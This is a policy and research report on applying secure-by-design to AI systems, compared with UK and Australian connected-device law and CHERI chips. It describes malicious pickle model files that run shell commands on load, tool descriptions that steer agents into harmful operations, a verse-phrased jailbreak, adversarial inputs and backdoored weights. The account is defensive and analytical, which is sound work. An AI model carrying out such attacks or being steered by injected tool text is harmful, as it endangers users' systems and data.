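# Secure by design for AI systems, compared with connected devices and semiconductors

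## What secure by design means, and the three technologies compared

Secure by design means that the maker builds security into a product from the start and remains responsible for that security throughout the product's life. The older practice in software is to sell a product first and fix it later, leaving customers to install the fixes. Governments applied secure by design to connected consumer devices and computer chips before they applied it to artificial intelligence (AI). In May 2024, the UK government published its *Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI*, a consultation on a voluntary code of practice. In the foreword, Viscount Camrose, a minister at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), wrote that the UK advocates secure by design for AI as it does for other technologies, "from consumer 'internet of things' products to semiconductors".

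Camrose did not argue for the likeness. The body of the consultation, DSIT's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* (web edition), lists what the department had already done under the heading of secure by design: an Act of Parliament that made security requirements for consumer devices compulsory, a code for app stores, and a prototype processor, developed with the chip designer Arm, that protects a computer's memory using Cambridge research known as CHERI. DSIT added that each technology has its own security challenges. A law that binds manufacturers and a processor that blocks a kind of programming error have little in common beyond the label, so it matters which of them AI is supposed to resemble.

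### Design and default

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from a dozen other countries wrote the fullest official definitions in a joint guide, updated in October 2023. In the text reproduced in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Overview*, a product is secure by design if its maker built it in a way that "reasonably protects against malicious cyber actors" who try to reach devices, data and infrastructure. This definition doesn't require a product to be free of vulnerabilities, and the agencies expect some to remain. A product is secure by default if it withstands common attacks out of the box, with little or no configuration and at no extra charge. The agencies compare this to seat belts, which every new car includes in its price. Their counter-example is a software vendor that charges more to connect a product to a single sign-on service,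 which lets staff reach all their programs from one well-guarded account.

For *“Security by Design” in Practice*, Lostri and Sherman (2024) interviewed experts at CISA, Google, Microsoft, CrowdStrike, Schneider Electric and an unnamed open-source organisation. The interviewees broadly agreed on what security by design means at a high level, but much less on how to carry it out, and those outside CISA generally felt that "by default" adds little. The sample is small and American, and the study leaves out hardware. British usage also blurs the two terms. The Ministry of Justice's *Secure by Default*, which follows the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, uses that name for embedding security from inception, which the joint guide calls "by design".

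Still, a product can have well-designed security features but insecure default settings. For example, a manufacturer might build sound encryption into a camera but ship it with the encryption switched off, so most buyers would never benefit from it.

### Three uses of one phrase

In its strictest sense, secure by design means building a system so that a whole class of flaw cannot occur. SQL injection, for example, is possible when a website pastes what a visitor types into a command in SQL, a language programs use to work with databases. If the visitor typed a fragment of SQL, the database runs it. Programmers can filter out suspicious characters, but they must remember to do so everywhere visitors can type. The joint guide describes manufacturers who fixed one faulty input check, after which researchers or attackers found other routes that the fix did not cover. A parameterised query prevents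 SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. Memory-safe programming languages similarly prevent programs from accessing memory outside what they have been allotted, and CHERI builds that protection into the processor. Google's experts told Lostri and Sherman that a company should choose its invariants, the properties that must always hold, and then build its programmers' tools so that nobody can break them.

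Legislators usually use "secure by design" in the more modest sense of baseline requirements, a short list of minimum duties that every maker of a product must meet. The UK's 2018 code for consumer devices has thirteen guidelines, the first of which is "no default passwords". *Security Best Practices* (Barrera, Bellman and van Oorschot, 2022) found that these guidelines describe outcomes to reach rather than steps to take. It also examined 1,013 items of device security advice that the government had compiled from other sources, and judged only 32% specific enough to act on. Vague duties are harder to enforce. Even a precise, well-enforced baseline mainly keeps the worst products off the market, and a device can meet every requirement and still have serious flaws.

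Elsewhere the phrase stands for managing security over a product's whole life, from the first idea to its retirement. Delivery teams in British government departments must meet the UK government's *Secure by Design Principles* throughout the life cycle of a digital service. For the start of that life there is a well-known method, threat modelling, which *Can I Check What I Designed?* (2026) describes in a study of software design tools. The engineers draw a diagram of the data that will flow between people, programs and data stores; the paper's example is a doctor editing a health record. For each element they then work through six kinds of threat, known by the initials STRIDE:

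- spoofing, or posing as someone else;
- tampering with data;
- repudiation, or denying an action afterwards;
- information disclosure;
- denial of service;
- elevation of privilege, or gaining powers that one should not have.

Finally, they choose protections against the threats they found. Later stages have had less attention. Interviewees at several companies warned Lostri and Sherman that the word "design" could lead organisations to focus on the design stage and neglect updates and retirement.

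The following sections treat these three uses separately, because success in one is little evidence of success in the others. A manufacturer can meet every baseline duty and document every stage of a product's life without removing a single class of flaw. There is also no agreed way to measure success. *Security by Design in Perspective* (Ghaffari-Tabrizi, Sherman and Rosenzweig, 2025), written after two years of research on software security by design, still lists developing metrics among the challenges.

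### The principles of 1975

The idea predates current policy by half a century. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder dealt with shared computers on which different users needed different powers. They conceded that nobody had a complete method for building a large system without security flaws. They attributed this to security being a negative requirement. A secure system must prevent all unauthorised use, and to prove that it does, its designers would have to show that they had anticipated every possible threat. Saltzer and Schroeder instead offered eight principles drawn from experience, in the section *Basic Principles of Information Protection*. Four of them come up repeatedly in the argument over AI.

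Least privilege means giving each program and user only the permissions the job requires, which limits the damage from an accident or a break-in. In an example from the paper's opening, an airline might let a reservation agent book and cancel seats for passengers whose names he can supply, but let only the boarding agent print the flight's passenger list.

Fail-safe defaults means denying access unless specified conditions are met. Saltzer and Schroeder favor this because it makes mistakes easier to notice. If a clerk forgets to put someone on a list of people to let in, that person complains and the clerk corrects the list, but probably nobody notices if he leaves someone off a list of people to keep out.

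Economy of mechanism means keeping the protective part of a system small and simple. Ordinary use does not reveal an unwanted way in, because users do not look for one, so someone has to inspect the mechanism line by line. A reviewer can do that in an afternoon for a password check of two hundred lines, but not for an operating system of tens of millions.

Complete mediation means checking every access to every object. If the owner of a file withdraws a colleague's permission while the colleague has the file open, a system that relies on its earlier check will let the colleague keep reading.

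*SoK* (Ruohonen, 2024) reviews 148 papers on safe and secure defaults, which descend from the fail-safe principle. The earliest date from the late 1990s, and publication picked up from the mid-2010s, which Ruohonen attributes largely to the insecurity of connected devices. The review lists 28 papers under embedded and connected devices, two under hardware and one under artificial intelligence. Ruohonen suspected the AI paper of containing "tortured phrases", the garbled synonyms found in some dubious papers. The search covered only peer-reviewed work in two publishers' libraries, and much AI research appears elsewhere, so the count of AI papers understates what existed. Still, the review suggests that device makers had provided far more experience of insecure defaults than AI developers had.

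### The parts of a device, a chip and an AI system

A connected device is an everyday object, such as a door lock or a thermostat, to which the manufacturer has added a network connection. It contains a small processor, a radio, sensors, perhaps a motor or a switch, and firmware, the built-in software that runs them. It often comes with a phone app and a remote service. Barrera and colleagues explain that such devices are hard to secure because many have little power, memory or processing capacity, some never receive updates, and faults become harder to address once a device has left the manufacturer. They divide a device's life into creation, installation, usage and decommissioning, and a device that gets a new owner returns to the installation stage. Sometimes an attacker wants only the device's network connection. The Mirai botnet, discovered in 2016, was a large group of hijacked connected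 devices controlled together.

A chip, or semiconductor, is a piece of silicon that can hold billions of tiny switches called transistors. Few companies make a chip from start to finish. A design company describes the circuit in code, often using processor designs licensed from a firm such as Arm. A foundry then manufactures the chip, and other firms may package and test it. Every processor has an instruction set, the basic operations it can perform. All software on the processor runs as these operations, so a weakness at this level can affect every program. Nobody can change a chip's circuits after it is sold, though firmware can work around some faults.

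An AI system is built around a model, a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. The model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine the output. Developers set the weights through training rather than by hand. A program gives the model an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. For the language models behind chatbots, the examples are at first mostly passages of text, and the desired output is the next word or part of a word. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a much smaller set of examples, that adapts an existing model to a task or a style of answering. The company that fine-tunes a model can be different from the one that first trained it.

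A prompt is the input the model receives in use. It may contain standing instructions from whoever built the application, a question from the user and documents from elsewhere, all in one sequence of text. An agent is an AI system in which the model's output triggers actions, such as searching files, running programs or sending email. The results come back to the model as new input, and the cycle can run for many steps without a person approving each one.

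UK government officials defined AI developers as those who "design, build, train, adapt, or combine AI models and applications". Under that definition, one product may have several developers, as well as a system operator who runs it in their own infrastructure.

MIT Sloan's *What is secure-by-design-AI?* lists among the new hazards model theft, prompt injection (text in the input that the model follows as an instruction, though the user did not intend it to) and data poisoning (harmful material planted in the training data to change how the model behaves). *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, by CISA officials Lai and Spring, classifies attacks by the attacker's goal. Some attackers want to change the model's outputs, for instance with an image that hides an object from security-camera software. Others want to extract its training data.

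| Technology | Part | Who usually makes it | What an attacker wants from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected device | Firmware | Device manufacturer, with code from suppliers | Control of the device and its network connection |
| Connected device | Sensors, motors, switches | Component makers | Pictures and sound, or a physical effect such as an open lock |
| Connected device | Phone app and remote service | App developers and service providers | Passwords, and access to many devices at once |
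| Chip | Circuit design | Design company, with licensed parts | A flaw that opens one program's memory to another |
| Chip | Finished silicon | Foundry, packaging and testing firms | A chance to copy the design or add a hidden circuit |
| Chip | Firmware and stored keys | Chip designer or device manufacturer | Keys with which to pose as the device or load other software |
| AI system | Training data | Website authors, data suppliers, the developer | Private records, or a place to plant harmful examples |
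| AI system | Weights | Developer, sometimes a second one for fine-tuning | A free copy of the model, or a lasting change in its behaviour |
| AI system | Prompts, tools and surrounding software | Application developer and system operator | Altered outputs, and use of whatever permissions the tools have |

Engineers write specifications for firmware and circuits, and can in principle check the finished product against them. No such specification exists for an AI model's weights. The developer chooses the data and the training procedure, then has to test the model to find out what it does.

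### Three views of the precedents

People who accept all this still disagree about what follows from it. Lai and Spring argue that AI is software, so existing secure by design practice applies to it, with some additions. DSIT wants AI to have its own baseline of duties, as consumer devices do, but also expects AI companies to follow its general code for software. Others would put the protection in hardware, or in the architecture of the system around the model, because they think some components will remain untrustworthy however careful their makers are. CHERI's designers have already applied that reasoning to ordinary programs. They assumed that programmers would keep making memory errors, so they built a processor that limits what an attacker can do with them.

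## The view that AI is software and existing practice applies

In their article for CISA, Lai and Spring start from the premise that AI is software. It uses statistical reasoning to turn data into predictions, recommendations or decisions, which makes it powerful but, in their view, still software. They conclude that makers of AI systems have the same obligations to their customers as other software makers, and should treat customers' security as a core business requirement.

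Their argument about attackers is more persuasive. Suppose a criminal wants a bank's fraud detector to approve a stolen card. He could study the model and craft a transaction that it misjudges, or he could break into the server that runs the model through an unpatched flaw and change the answer there. Criminals already know how to do the second. Lai and Spring conclude that weaknesses specific to AI matter mainly when the rest of the system is secure. They also complain that AI engineers have skipped standard practices to save time, creating technical debt, which is work that grows the longer it is put off.

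The article calls for programs that read model files to guard against code hidden in those files and to be written in memory-safe languages. It also calls for AI engineers to adopt CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifiers, the software industry's public numbers for particular flaws. Models, along with their training data and other dependencies, should appear in bills of materials, which are machine-readable lists of a product's components. The article names data management as one area where AI differs from other software.

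### Model files that can run code

The demand about model files is the argument's strongest example, because the flaw is ordinary and engineers know how to remove it. After training, a model's weights are stored in tensors, which are grids of numbers, inside the objects of a Python program. To share the model, the developer has to save those objects to a file from which someone else's program can rebuild them. Python has a built-in tool for this called pickle, and PyTorch, the main software library for developing models, uses it in its standard save function.

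A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding objects, which Python carries out when it loads the file. Most are harmless, such as creating a list or storing a number. But one instruction, GLOBAL, fetches a function by name from the Python installation, and another, REDUCE, calls that function with arguments that also come from the file. A legitimate library might use the pair to call its own routine for reading weights into a tensor. In the attack described in *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026), GLOBAL fetches `posix.system`, which passes commands to the operating system, and REDUCE calls it with whatever command the attacker has written. In an example from *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025), the command deletes all the files on the victim's machine. Loading the file runs the command, even if the victim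 never queries the model.

One defence is to restrict which functions a pickle file may call. PyTorch's restricted loader does this with a list of permitted functions, and it has been the default since version 2.6. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only as pickle files. In 219 of them, about 15%, at least one model needed a function outside the list, so the loader would refuse it. Some library maintainers turn the protection off for this reason. In PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, an attacker could run code even through the restricted loader, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database.

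Safetensors, a format that the model-sharing company Hugging Face released in 2022, removes the instructions. A safetensors file starts with a number giving the length of its header. The header lists the tensors by name, with details such as the type of number each one holds, and the loader uses it to place the numbers that make up the rest of the file. The format has no instruction for fetching or calling a function, so an attacker cannot write one into the file. This is secure by design in the strict sense, like the parameterised query that prevents SQL injection. The drawback is that the file cannot hold the model's architecture, so the receiving program has to get that elsewhere. A badly written loader could still mishandle a malformed file, a risk that memory-safe languages reduce. The format also offers no protection against harmful weights, so a model with a backdoor trained into it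 loads normally.

By 2026 developers had moved most new models away from pickle. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found pickle-based models in 929 (9.3%). The most popular of these, published by OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month. Kellas and colleagues had reported a much higher share, 44.9%, in March 2025, but they counted popular repositories of every age rather than only new ones, so the difference does not measure a one-year decline. Old pickle files persist because owners who convert a model to safetensors often leave the pickle version beside it for users whose programs expect it.

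Many of the conversions were not the owners' idea either. Hugging Face built a tool that lets anyone convert a public model and send its owner a request to accept the new file. Casey and colleagues collected 43,596 such requests and found that most developers ignored them. In *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), Hugging Face describes safetensors as already the default format for distributing models on its site, and says it is working with the PyTorch team so that PyTorch, the library people use to make the models, may save them that way too.

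### How common ordinary flaws are

Lai and Spring gave no figures for ordinary flaws in AI software, but researchers have since counted them in several ways. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) searched the security advisories on GitHub, a site where programmers share source code, for terms connected with large language models (LLMs). They found 295 advisories from January 2025 to January 2026. The most frequent weaknesses were familiar ones: code injection (24 times), command injection (22) and unsafe deserialisation (22). Deserialisation means rebuilding objects from a file or message, so this last category includes the pickle problem. One of the advisories reports that problem in vLLM, an inference server (a program that runs a model and answers requests to it). Shifat and colleagues found no coding weakness specific to LLMs.

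Their method makes that result somewhat likely from the start. The advisories classify flaws by the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of known types of software weakness, and researchers tend to report flaws that a maintainer can fix by changing code. A weakness that is outside the catalogue and can't be fixed that way would rarely turn up. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) also found that most flaws in LLM software resemble conventional ones. But the flaws in which the model itself is part of the attack, which it analysed separately, had a significantly different mix of weaknesses, and 51.2% of them were rated "critical", a much larger share than among conventional flaws.

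Missing logins are another common fault. Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer, has no built-in authentication. A normal installation accepts connections only from the same machine, which is a safe default. The official package for Docker, a system for running software in containers, accepts them from any network in its standard setup, and many tutorials tell users to open the normal version in the same way. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned the IPv4 internet every day for a year and found 10,473 publicly reachable installations on the first day, in February 2025, and 16,059 on the last. A stranger who finds one can use its computing power and copy or delete its models.

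Xu and colleagues then checked whether owners were installing the fixes for five known vulnerabilities. Among addresses running a version older than the fix, only 0.43% to 2.90%, depending on the vulnerability, later upgraded in place. This probably understates upgrades, because a machine that changed its address and version together would look like one server disappearing and another appearing. Address changes also mean that the 152,137 addresses seen over the year do not represent 152,137 separate installations, and more than a quarter of them appeared on only one day.

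The third group of studies concerns the connectors between agents and their tools. Many follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in late 2024. An MCP server is a program that does things for an agent, such as querying a database or editing files. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, took the source code of 14,353 servers from the public registry and searched it for patterns typical of eight kinds of weakness. The scanner flagged 9.57% of the servers for exposing themselves to a network without authentication. Kraishan then checked 42 of these findings by hand, judged 30 of them real, and scaled the estimate down accordingly:

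9.57% × 30/42 ≈ 6.8%

Only 7 of 42 command injection findings were real, so the estimate fell from 1.06% to 0.18%. The corrections depend on one person's judgement of small samples, but they show how inaccurate raw scanner counts can be. The scanner found no server with instructions to the model hidden in a tool's description, although it would have missed disguised instructions.

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026), an independent researcher, tested running servers instead of reading their code. Padilla probed 414 servers on the public internet in July 2026 and found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting, including SQL injection. Padilla also found that 91.8% of the servers lacked OAuth, a widely used standard for authorising access. Lacking OAuth does not necessarily make a server insecure, because a server that only gives out bus times doesn't need to know who is asking, and there are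 other ways to check.

Ordinary flaws are clearly plentiful in AI software, as Lai and Spring expected. But these studies count weaknesses, not attacks, so they don't show whether most attackers use those flaws. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, also give a reason to doubt that ordinary flaws should come first. They analysed 67,057 servers across six registries and identified 833 (about 1.2%) as vulnerable. But an attacker who controls a tool's description can steer the model into harmful operations without using a coding flaw, and the program hosting the model will carry them out without checking. A coding flaw can make the damage worse.

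### What NIST adds to ordinary practice

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes much of the guidance on applying existing software practice to AI. Its Secure Software Development Framework covers secure development in general, and a 2024 supplement, SP 800-218A, extends the framework to generative AI and large general-purpose models. Most of the supplement applies familiar practices to AI, such as controlling who can alter the code, testing it before release and responding to reports of vulnerabilities. The supplement also covers weights and training data, which ordinary software lacks. It recommends that developers protect both against theft and tampering, and check training data for signs of poisoning before using it.

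NIST has two further projects for organisations that use AI as well as those that make it. The draft Cyber AI Profile adapts the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework, which helps organisations decide on security priorities. The control overlays are more detailed, and Mondaq, a legal news site, describes them as a complement to the profile. They build on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls such as limits on who may log in. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls with guidance, adapted from a general baseline. NIST plans overlays for generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. NIST (2025) suggested mapping the controls for developers to the practices in SP 800-218A, so that developers could build on their existing procedures.

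NIST has moved slowly on the overlays. It published a concept paper in August 2025 and aimed to issue a first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began that October. In January 2026 it released an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI. On 20 October 2026, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still offered only the concept paper and the outline. NIST renamed the project that day because an executive order of 29 September required agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", but it did not change the documents already issued.

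Developers who accepted Lai and Spring's argument in 2024 would also have struggled to find guidance on designing a system around a model. For *Designing Secure AI-based Systems*, Schneider, Saha and colleagues (2024) searched the publications of 20 standards and security organisations, including CISA and NIST. They selected 42 documents that might cover the architecture of AI systems, but none gave any guidance on it. They also screened 1,161 academic articles and kept three, from which they drew 16 guidelines, several of them more about ethics than security. The study covered only architecture, so it is not evidence against applying existing practice to patching or coding, but it does suggest that existing practice had less to offer on design.

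### The limit that CISA concedes

Lai and Spring accept that some problems will remain after AI engineers adopt all the standard practices. Their main example is the adversarial input, which is designed to force a wrong classification and can cause a self-driving car to misbehave. They write that this problem is conceptually similar to a failure of input validation but differs from it in practice.

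SQL has a grammar, so a programmer can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands apart from data. But an image that fools a classifier may be entirely valid, with a permitted value for every pixel. The programmer can't write a format rule that accepts harmless images and rejects this one, because the error comes from the function that the model learned in training.

Lai and Spring still put the conventional parts first because, they argue, an attacker who wants to change a model's output can do so by breaking into the underlying system. This is a good argument when the attacker has a choice, but it is much weaker when he can reach only the input. A burglar whose patterned jacket hides him from a camera has no access to the server and needs none, and the jacket still works after the owner has installed every patch. A stranger who attacks an AI assistant by sending it an email is in the same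 position.

Attackers can sometimes extract a model's training data, so Lai and Spring also suggest that a risk-neutral policy would restrict access to a model as tightly as access to that data. Taken literally, this policy would stop a hospital from offering the public a chatbot trained on patient records, even if the surrounding software were well written.

### Whether a model's behaviour can be a numbered vulnerability

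The call for CVE identifiers does not specify what should get one. CVE-2025-32434, the flaw in PyTorch's restricted loader, is an easy case. The entry names the package, the affected versions and the conditions under which the flaw appears. A system administrator can check which version she has. A programmer can correct the loader, and anyone can then repeat the attack to confirm that it fails.

A chatbot might refuse to explain how to pick a lock, but explain it if the user asks in verse. There may be no faulty line of code. The developer can train the model to refuse that poem, but this changes weights that also affect other answers, and a different poem may still work. Even the original poem might succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. If the developer runs the model as an online service, it may also change the model without telling customers, which makes the "affected versions"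 field of a CVE record hard to fill in. These are serious reasons not to give such behaviour a CVE number. But a company that has built the model into its own product needs to hear about the failure, and it will hear sooner if everyone uses the same name for it.

Many failures that involve a model also involve a defect in the code around it, which narrows the dispute. For example, one GitHub advisory describes a flaw in spacy-llm, a package for using language models in text processing, that let an attacker run code through a prompt template. The advisory correctly labels this as code injection, but GitHub's form has no field for recording that the attack passes through prompts and the text that the model generates. Shifat and colleagues therefore read 100 advisories by hand and sorted them using a list of LLM risks from OWASP, a software security non-profit. They put 44 under supply chain,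 20 under excessive agency (giving a model more power than it should have) and 18 under prompt injection. They put 37 of the advisories under more than one heading.

So maintainers already publish entries for attacks that work through a model when the surrounding program did something it should not have, such as passing the model's output to a command line. The lock-picking poem involves no such defect. None of the 100 advisories fell under OWASP's heading for misinformation, where the harm lies in the model's answer itself, though Shifat and colleagues caution that this may reflect what people report rather than how rare the problem is. Adding a field for the model's part in an attack would fix the gap in the spacy-llm entry, but it would not settle how to handle the poem.

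### CISA's pledge and its results

In May 2024, CISA launched the voluntary *Secure by Design Pledge*, its main attempt to get companies to act on secure by design. Makers of business software that sign it agree to make a good-faith effort towards seven goals. These include wider use of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, as well as fewer default passwords, reducing whole classes of vulnerability, and publishing accurate CVE entries. None of the seven goals deals specifically with models or training data, which fits the view that AI is software like any other.

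Many companies signed CISA's Secure by Design pledge. ITPro's *Nearly 70 software vendors sign up to CISA’s cyber resilience program* covered the first group, CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers* later listed 267, and Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal*, a blog post from a security firm, put the total at 367 in 2026. It is harder to tell what the pledge achieved, because CISA lets each company decide how to meet a goal and how to demonstrate that it has. A company may start with a few products and publish a plan for the others. Signatories told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that they liked this flexibility, and one promised that customers would be able to schedule automatic updates for its firewall by the following September.

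Evidence of the results comes mainly from the companies themselves. CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* collects their accounts without endorsing the companies or their products. Each company chose its own evidence, so nobody can combine the reports or compare them fairly. CISA has claimed "tangible improvements" from the programme, but the first accomplishment it lists is the launch of the pledge. No independent study appears to have measured whether the signatories' products now have fewer vulnerabilities. The pledge, unlike the UK's law on consumer devices, is not legally binding. As ITPro pointed out, this leaves CISA with little recourse if a company signs and does nothing.

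## Connected devices: from a voluntary code to law

The UK's device law also began as a voluntary scheme. In April 2024 the government made the first three of the 2018 code's thirteen guidelines compulsory, in a narrower form. DSIT's case for an AI baseline relies on this history, so it matters how well the code and the law worked. The Mirai botnet shows why people might expect such a short list of duties to help.

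### How Mirai spread

Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, reconstructed the botnet's growth from its source code, which appeared on a hacking forum in September 2016, and from seven months of network measurements. The infection spread in five steps:

1. An infected device sent probes to random internet addresses to find machines running Telnet, an old service for logging in remotely and typing commands.
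2. When a machine answered, the malware tried ten pairs of usernames and passwords, drawn at random from a built-in list of 62.
3. If a pair worked, the malware sent the machine's address and the login to a server that the attackers controlled.
4. A second program logged in, worked out what kind of system the machine had, and installed a matching copy of Mirai.
5. The new copy deleted its own file, disguised its name and shut down rival malware. It then started scanning for more victims while it waited for orders to attack.

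Many of the passwords on the list were factory settings. For example, `xc3511` opened a Chinese-made video recorder, `7ujMko0admin` opened a Dahua camera, and `123456` and `admin` worked on other cameras. If a device still had one of the 62 logins, each visit had a 10 in 62 chance of success, about one in six.

The researchers monitored 4.7 million internet addresses and recognised Mirai's probes because a normally random number in each one always equalled the destination address. They counted 116.2 billion of these probes, an average of more than a hundred a day for each address. A device with a listed password and an open Telnet port would probably have been infected within a day. Restarting it cleared the infection but did not change the password.

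Mirai started scanning on 1 August 2016. In the first minute 834 devices were scanning. Mirai had infected about 11,000 devices within ten minutes and 64,500 within 20 hours, and the total settled at 200,000 to 300,000 in September. Antonakakis and colleagues estimated these figures by counting only the machines that were scanning at the start of each hour. They did not count every address that sent probes, 55.4 million in all, because a home's internet address can change often. The attackers used the devices to flood websites with traffic. One flood, against the security news site Krebs on Security, exceeded 600 gigabits per second.

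In late November a new variant of Mirai began to exploit a flaw in the service that internet providers use to manage home routers remotely. This briefly raised the number of infected devices to 600,000, the figure often given for Mirai's size, so passwords alone do not explain that figure. The provider Deutsche Telekom patched its customers' routers soon after the attack, which probably accounts for much of the later decline. About 100,000 infected devices remained by the end of February 2017.

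### Why the duty falls on the maker

Mirai's original method only worked because many devices shared a password. Suppose a manufacturer gives each camera its own password of eight random lowercase letters and digits, and prints it on the label. There are 36⁸, or about 2.8 trillion, possible passwords, so ten guesses would almost certainly fail, and learning one camera's password does not help with the next. The manufacturer has to generate the passwords and print the labels, but not find every flaw in its software. A few companies could also make a large difference. Antonakakis and colleagues found that the market shares and design decisions of a handful of manufacturers strongly influenced which devices ended up in the botnet.

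The alternative is to ask owners to change their passwords, as many government campaigns do. Van Harten, Hernández Gañán and colleagues tested that advice in a laboratory in the Netherlands in *Am I Just Dumb?* (2026). They gave 28 people official advice to change the default password, and each person tried to follow it on three of six bestselling devices, which included a camera, a printer and a smart plug. In 33 of the 84 attempts, the participant found no password setting. In another 50, the participant found only the password for an online account with the manufacturer, and in 49 of those, wrongly concluded that they had followed the advice. In the remaining attempt, the participant found a password on the device itself, a printer's PIN that was already unique to that printer.

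None of the six devices appeared to have a shared factory password, so the participants were looking for something that probably wasn't there. This is some evidence that popular products have improved since 2016, though six devices are far too few to represent the market. The study is more useful as evidence about owners, because participants couldn't tell whether the advice applied even with the device in front of them and ten minutes to check.

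### Thirteen guidelines and a European standard

The 2018 code put passwords first, followed by a policy for handling reports of vulnerabilities and by software updates. The other ten guidelines cover:

- storing passwords and other sensitive data securely;
- communicating securely;
- minimising exposed attack surfaces, meaning the points that an attacker can reach;
- checking the integrity of software;
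- protecting personal data;
- coping with outages;
- monitoring the data that devices report about themselves;
- making personal data easy to delete;
- making devices easy to install and maintain;
- validating input.

The code addressed manufacturers, service providers, app developers and retailers, but not owners. Barrera and colleagues matched its thirteen guidelines to the stages of a device's life and found that all of them applied at least partly to the creation stage, before anyone buys the device.

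Manufacturers sell the same devices in many countries, so a British code would have had limited effect on its own. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the guidelines into an international specification, TS 103 645, in February 2019, and then into a European standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020. The standard kept the thirteen headings and put more detailed requirements under each. ETSI also published a specification for assessing whether a product meets the standard.

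The detail was needed because, as Barrera and colleagues found, the code described outcomes rather than steps. For example, "Make systems resilient to outages" doesn't specify what an engineer should build or how an inspector can tell whether she has built enough. A smart lock that opens with an ordinary key during a power cut might pass, and so might one that stays locked but restarts quickly. If a legislator had made all thirteen guidelines compulsory as written, manufacturers and regulators would have argued over what many of them required.

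### Why the government legislated

Few manufacturers seem to have followed even the simple parts of the code. Its second guideline was to give security researchers a way to report flaws, which takes little effort. Since 2018 the consultancy Copper Horse has checked every year whether makers of popular connected devices around the world do this. The latest report, *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026), gives the figures for every year. The share rose from 9.7% in 2018 to only 21.6% in 2021, when the UK government introduced its bill. The sample is global and many of these companies may never have heard of a British code, but the figures suggest that voluntary adoption was slow.

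DSIT's *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024) also reports that consumers assume connected devices are secure, although many lack even minimal protection. A buyer comparing two cameras in a shop can see the price and picture quality, but not whether every camera of the same model has the same password. A manufacturer therefore gains little by spending money on better passwords. DSIT cites the security company Kaspersky's finding that attacks on connected devices doubled between 2020 and 2021.

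### Three duties that an outsider can check

The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (PSTI) Act came into force in December 2022. Regulations under the Act set out three duties, which have applied since 29 April 2024:

- A factory-set password must be unique to the unit. It must not be guessable or come from a counted series such as "password1", "password2".
- The manufacturer must publish at least one contact for reporting security problems, and say when the person reporting will get an acknowledgement and progress updates.
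- The manufacturer must publish the minimum period for which the product will receive security updates.

According to the official guidance, *Regulations: consumer connectable product security*, the duties derive from the first three principles of the 2018 code. They also avoid much of the vagueness that critics complained about, because someone outside the company can check them. An inspector can buy two cameras and compare the passwords, then check the manufacturer's website for the contact and the update period. As Panesar and colleagues put it, a disclosure policy "is either accessible online, or it is not". Two different passwords might still come from a predictable formula, but an inspector can buy more units to check for one.

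Choosing duties that are easy to check made the law weaker than the code. The code's third guideline was to keep software updated, whereas the law only requires manufacturers to state how long they will provide updates. A manufacturer that announces a short period and keeps to it has complied. Two of the three duties concern published information, so a company can meet them without changing the product.

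The law covers importers and retailers as well as manufacturers, and a shop that sells another company's camera under its own brand counts as the manufacturer. It exempts some products, including medical devices, smart meters, most laptops and, since February 2025, most road vehicles. Every other product must come with a statement of compliance. The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) enforces the rules and can order a company to comply, stop selling a product or recall it. OPSS's *Consumer connectable product security regulations* explains that ignoring such an order is a criminal offence. The maximum fine for breaching the law's duties is £10 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, plus up to £20,000 a day if the breach continues.

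Australia has since adopted nearly the same law. Its rules took effect on 4 March 2026 and replaced a voluntary code, according to the law firm MinterEllison's *Cyber security standards for consumer smart devices*. The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Factsheet security standards for smart devices and consumer grade rules* describes three standards that closely follow the UK regulations and the first three principles of EN 303 645. Manufacturers must say when updates will end. The United States has chosen a label, which can help buyers pick better products but does not by itself remove worse ones from sale. In January 2026, Panesar and colleagues still listed the Federal Communications Commission's labelling programme among upcoming measures.

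### How ready manufacturers were

DSIT commissioned a study of manufacturers between November 2023 and April 2024, just before the duties applied. The researchers mapped 394 manufacturers selling in the UK and 1,024 of their products, and tried to interview the companies by telephone. They also searched the public information of 70 companies for signs of compliance.

| Duty | Survey: met for all products | Desk check of 70 companies |
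|---|---|---|
| Passwords | 17 of 33 (52%) | 32 (46%) fully or somewhat compliant |
| Contact for reporting flaws | 19 of 33 (58%) | 24 (about a third) with public evidence of compliance |
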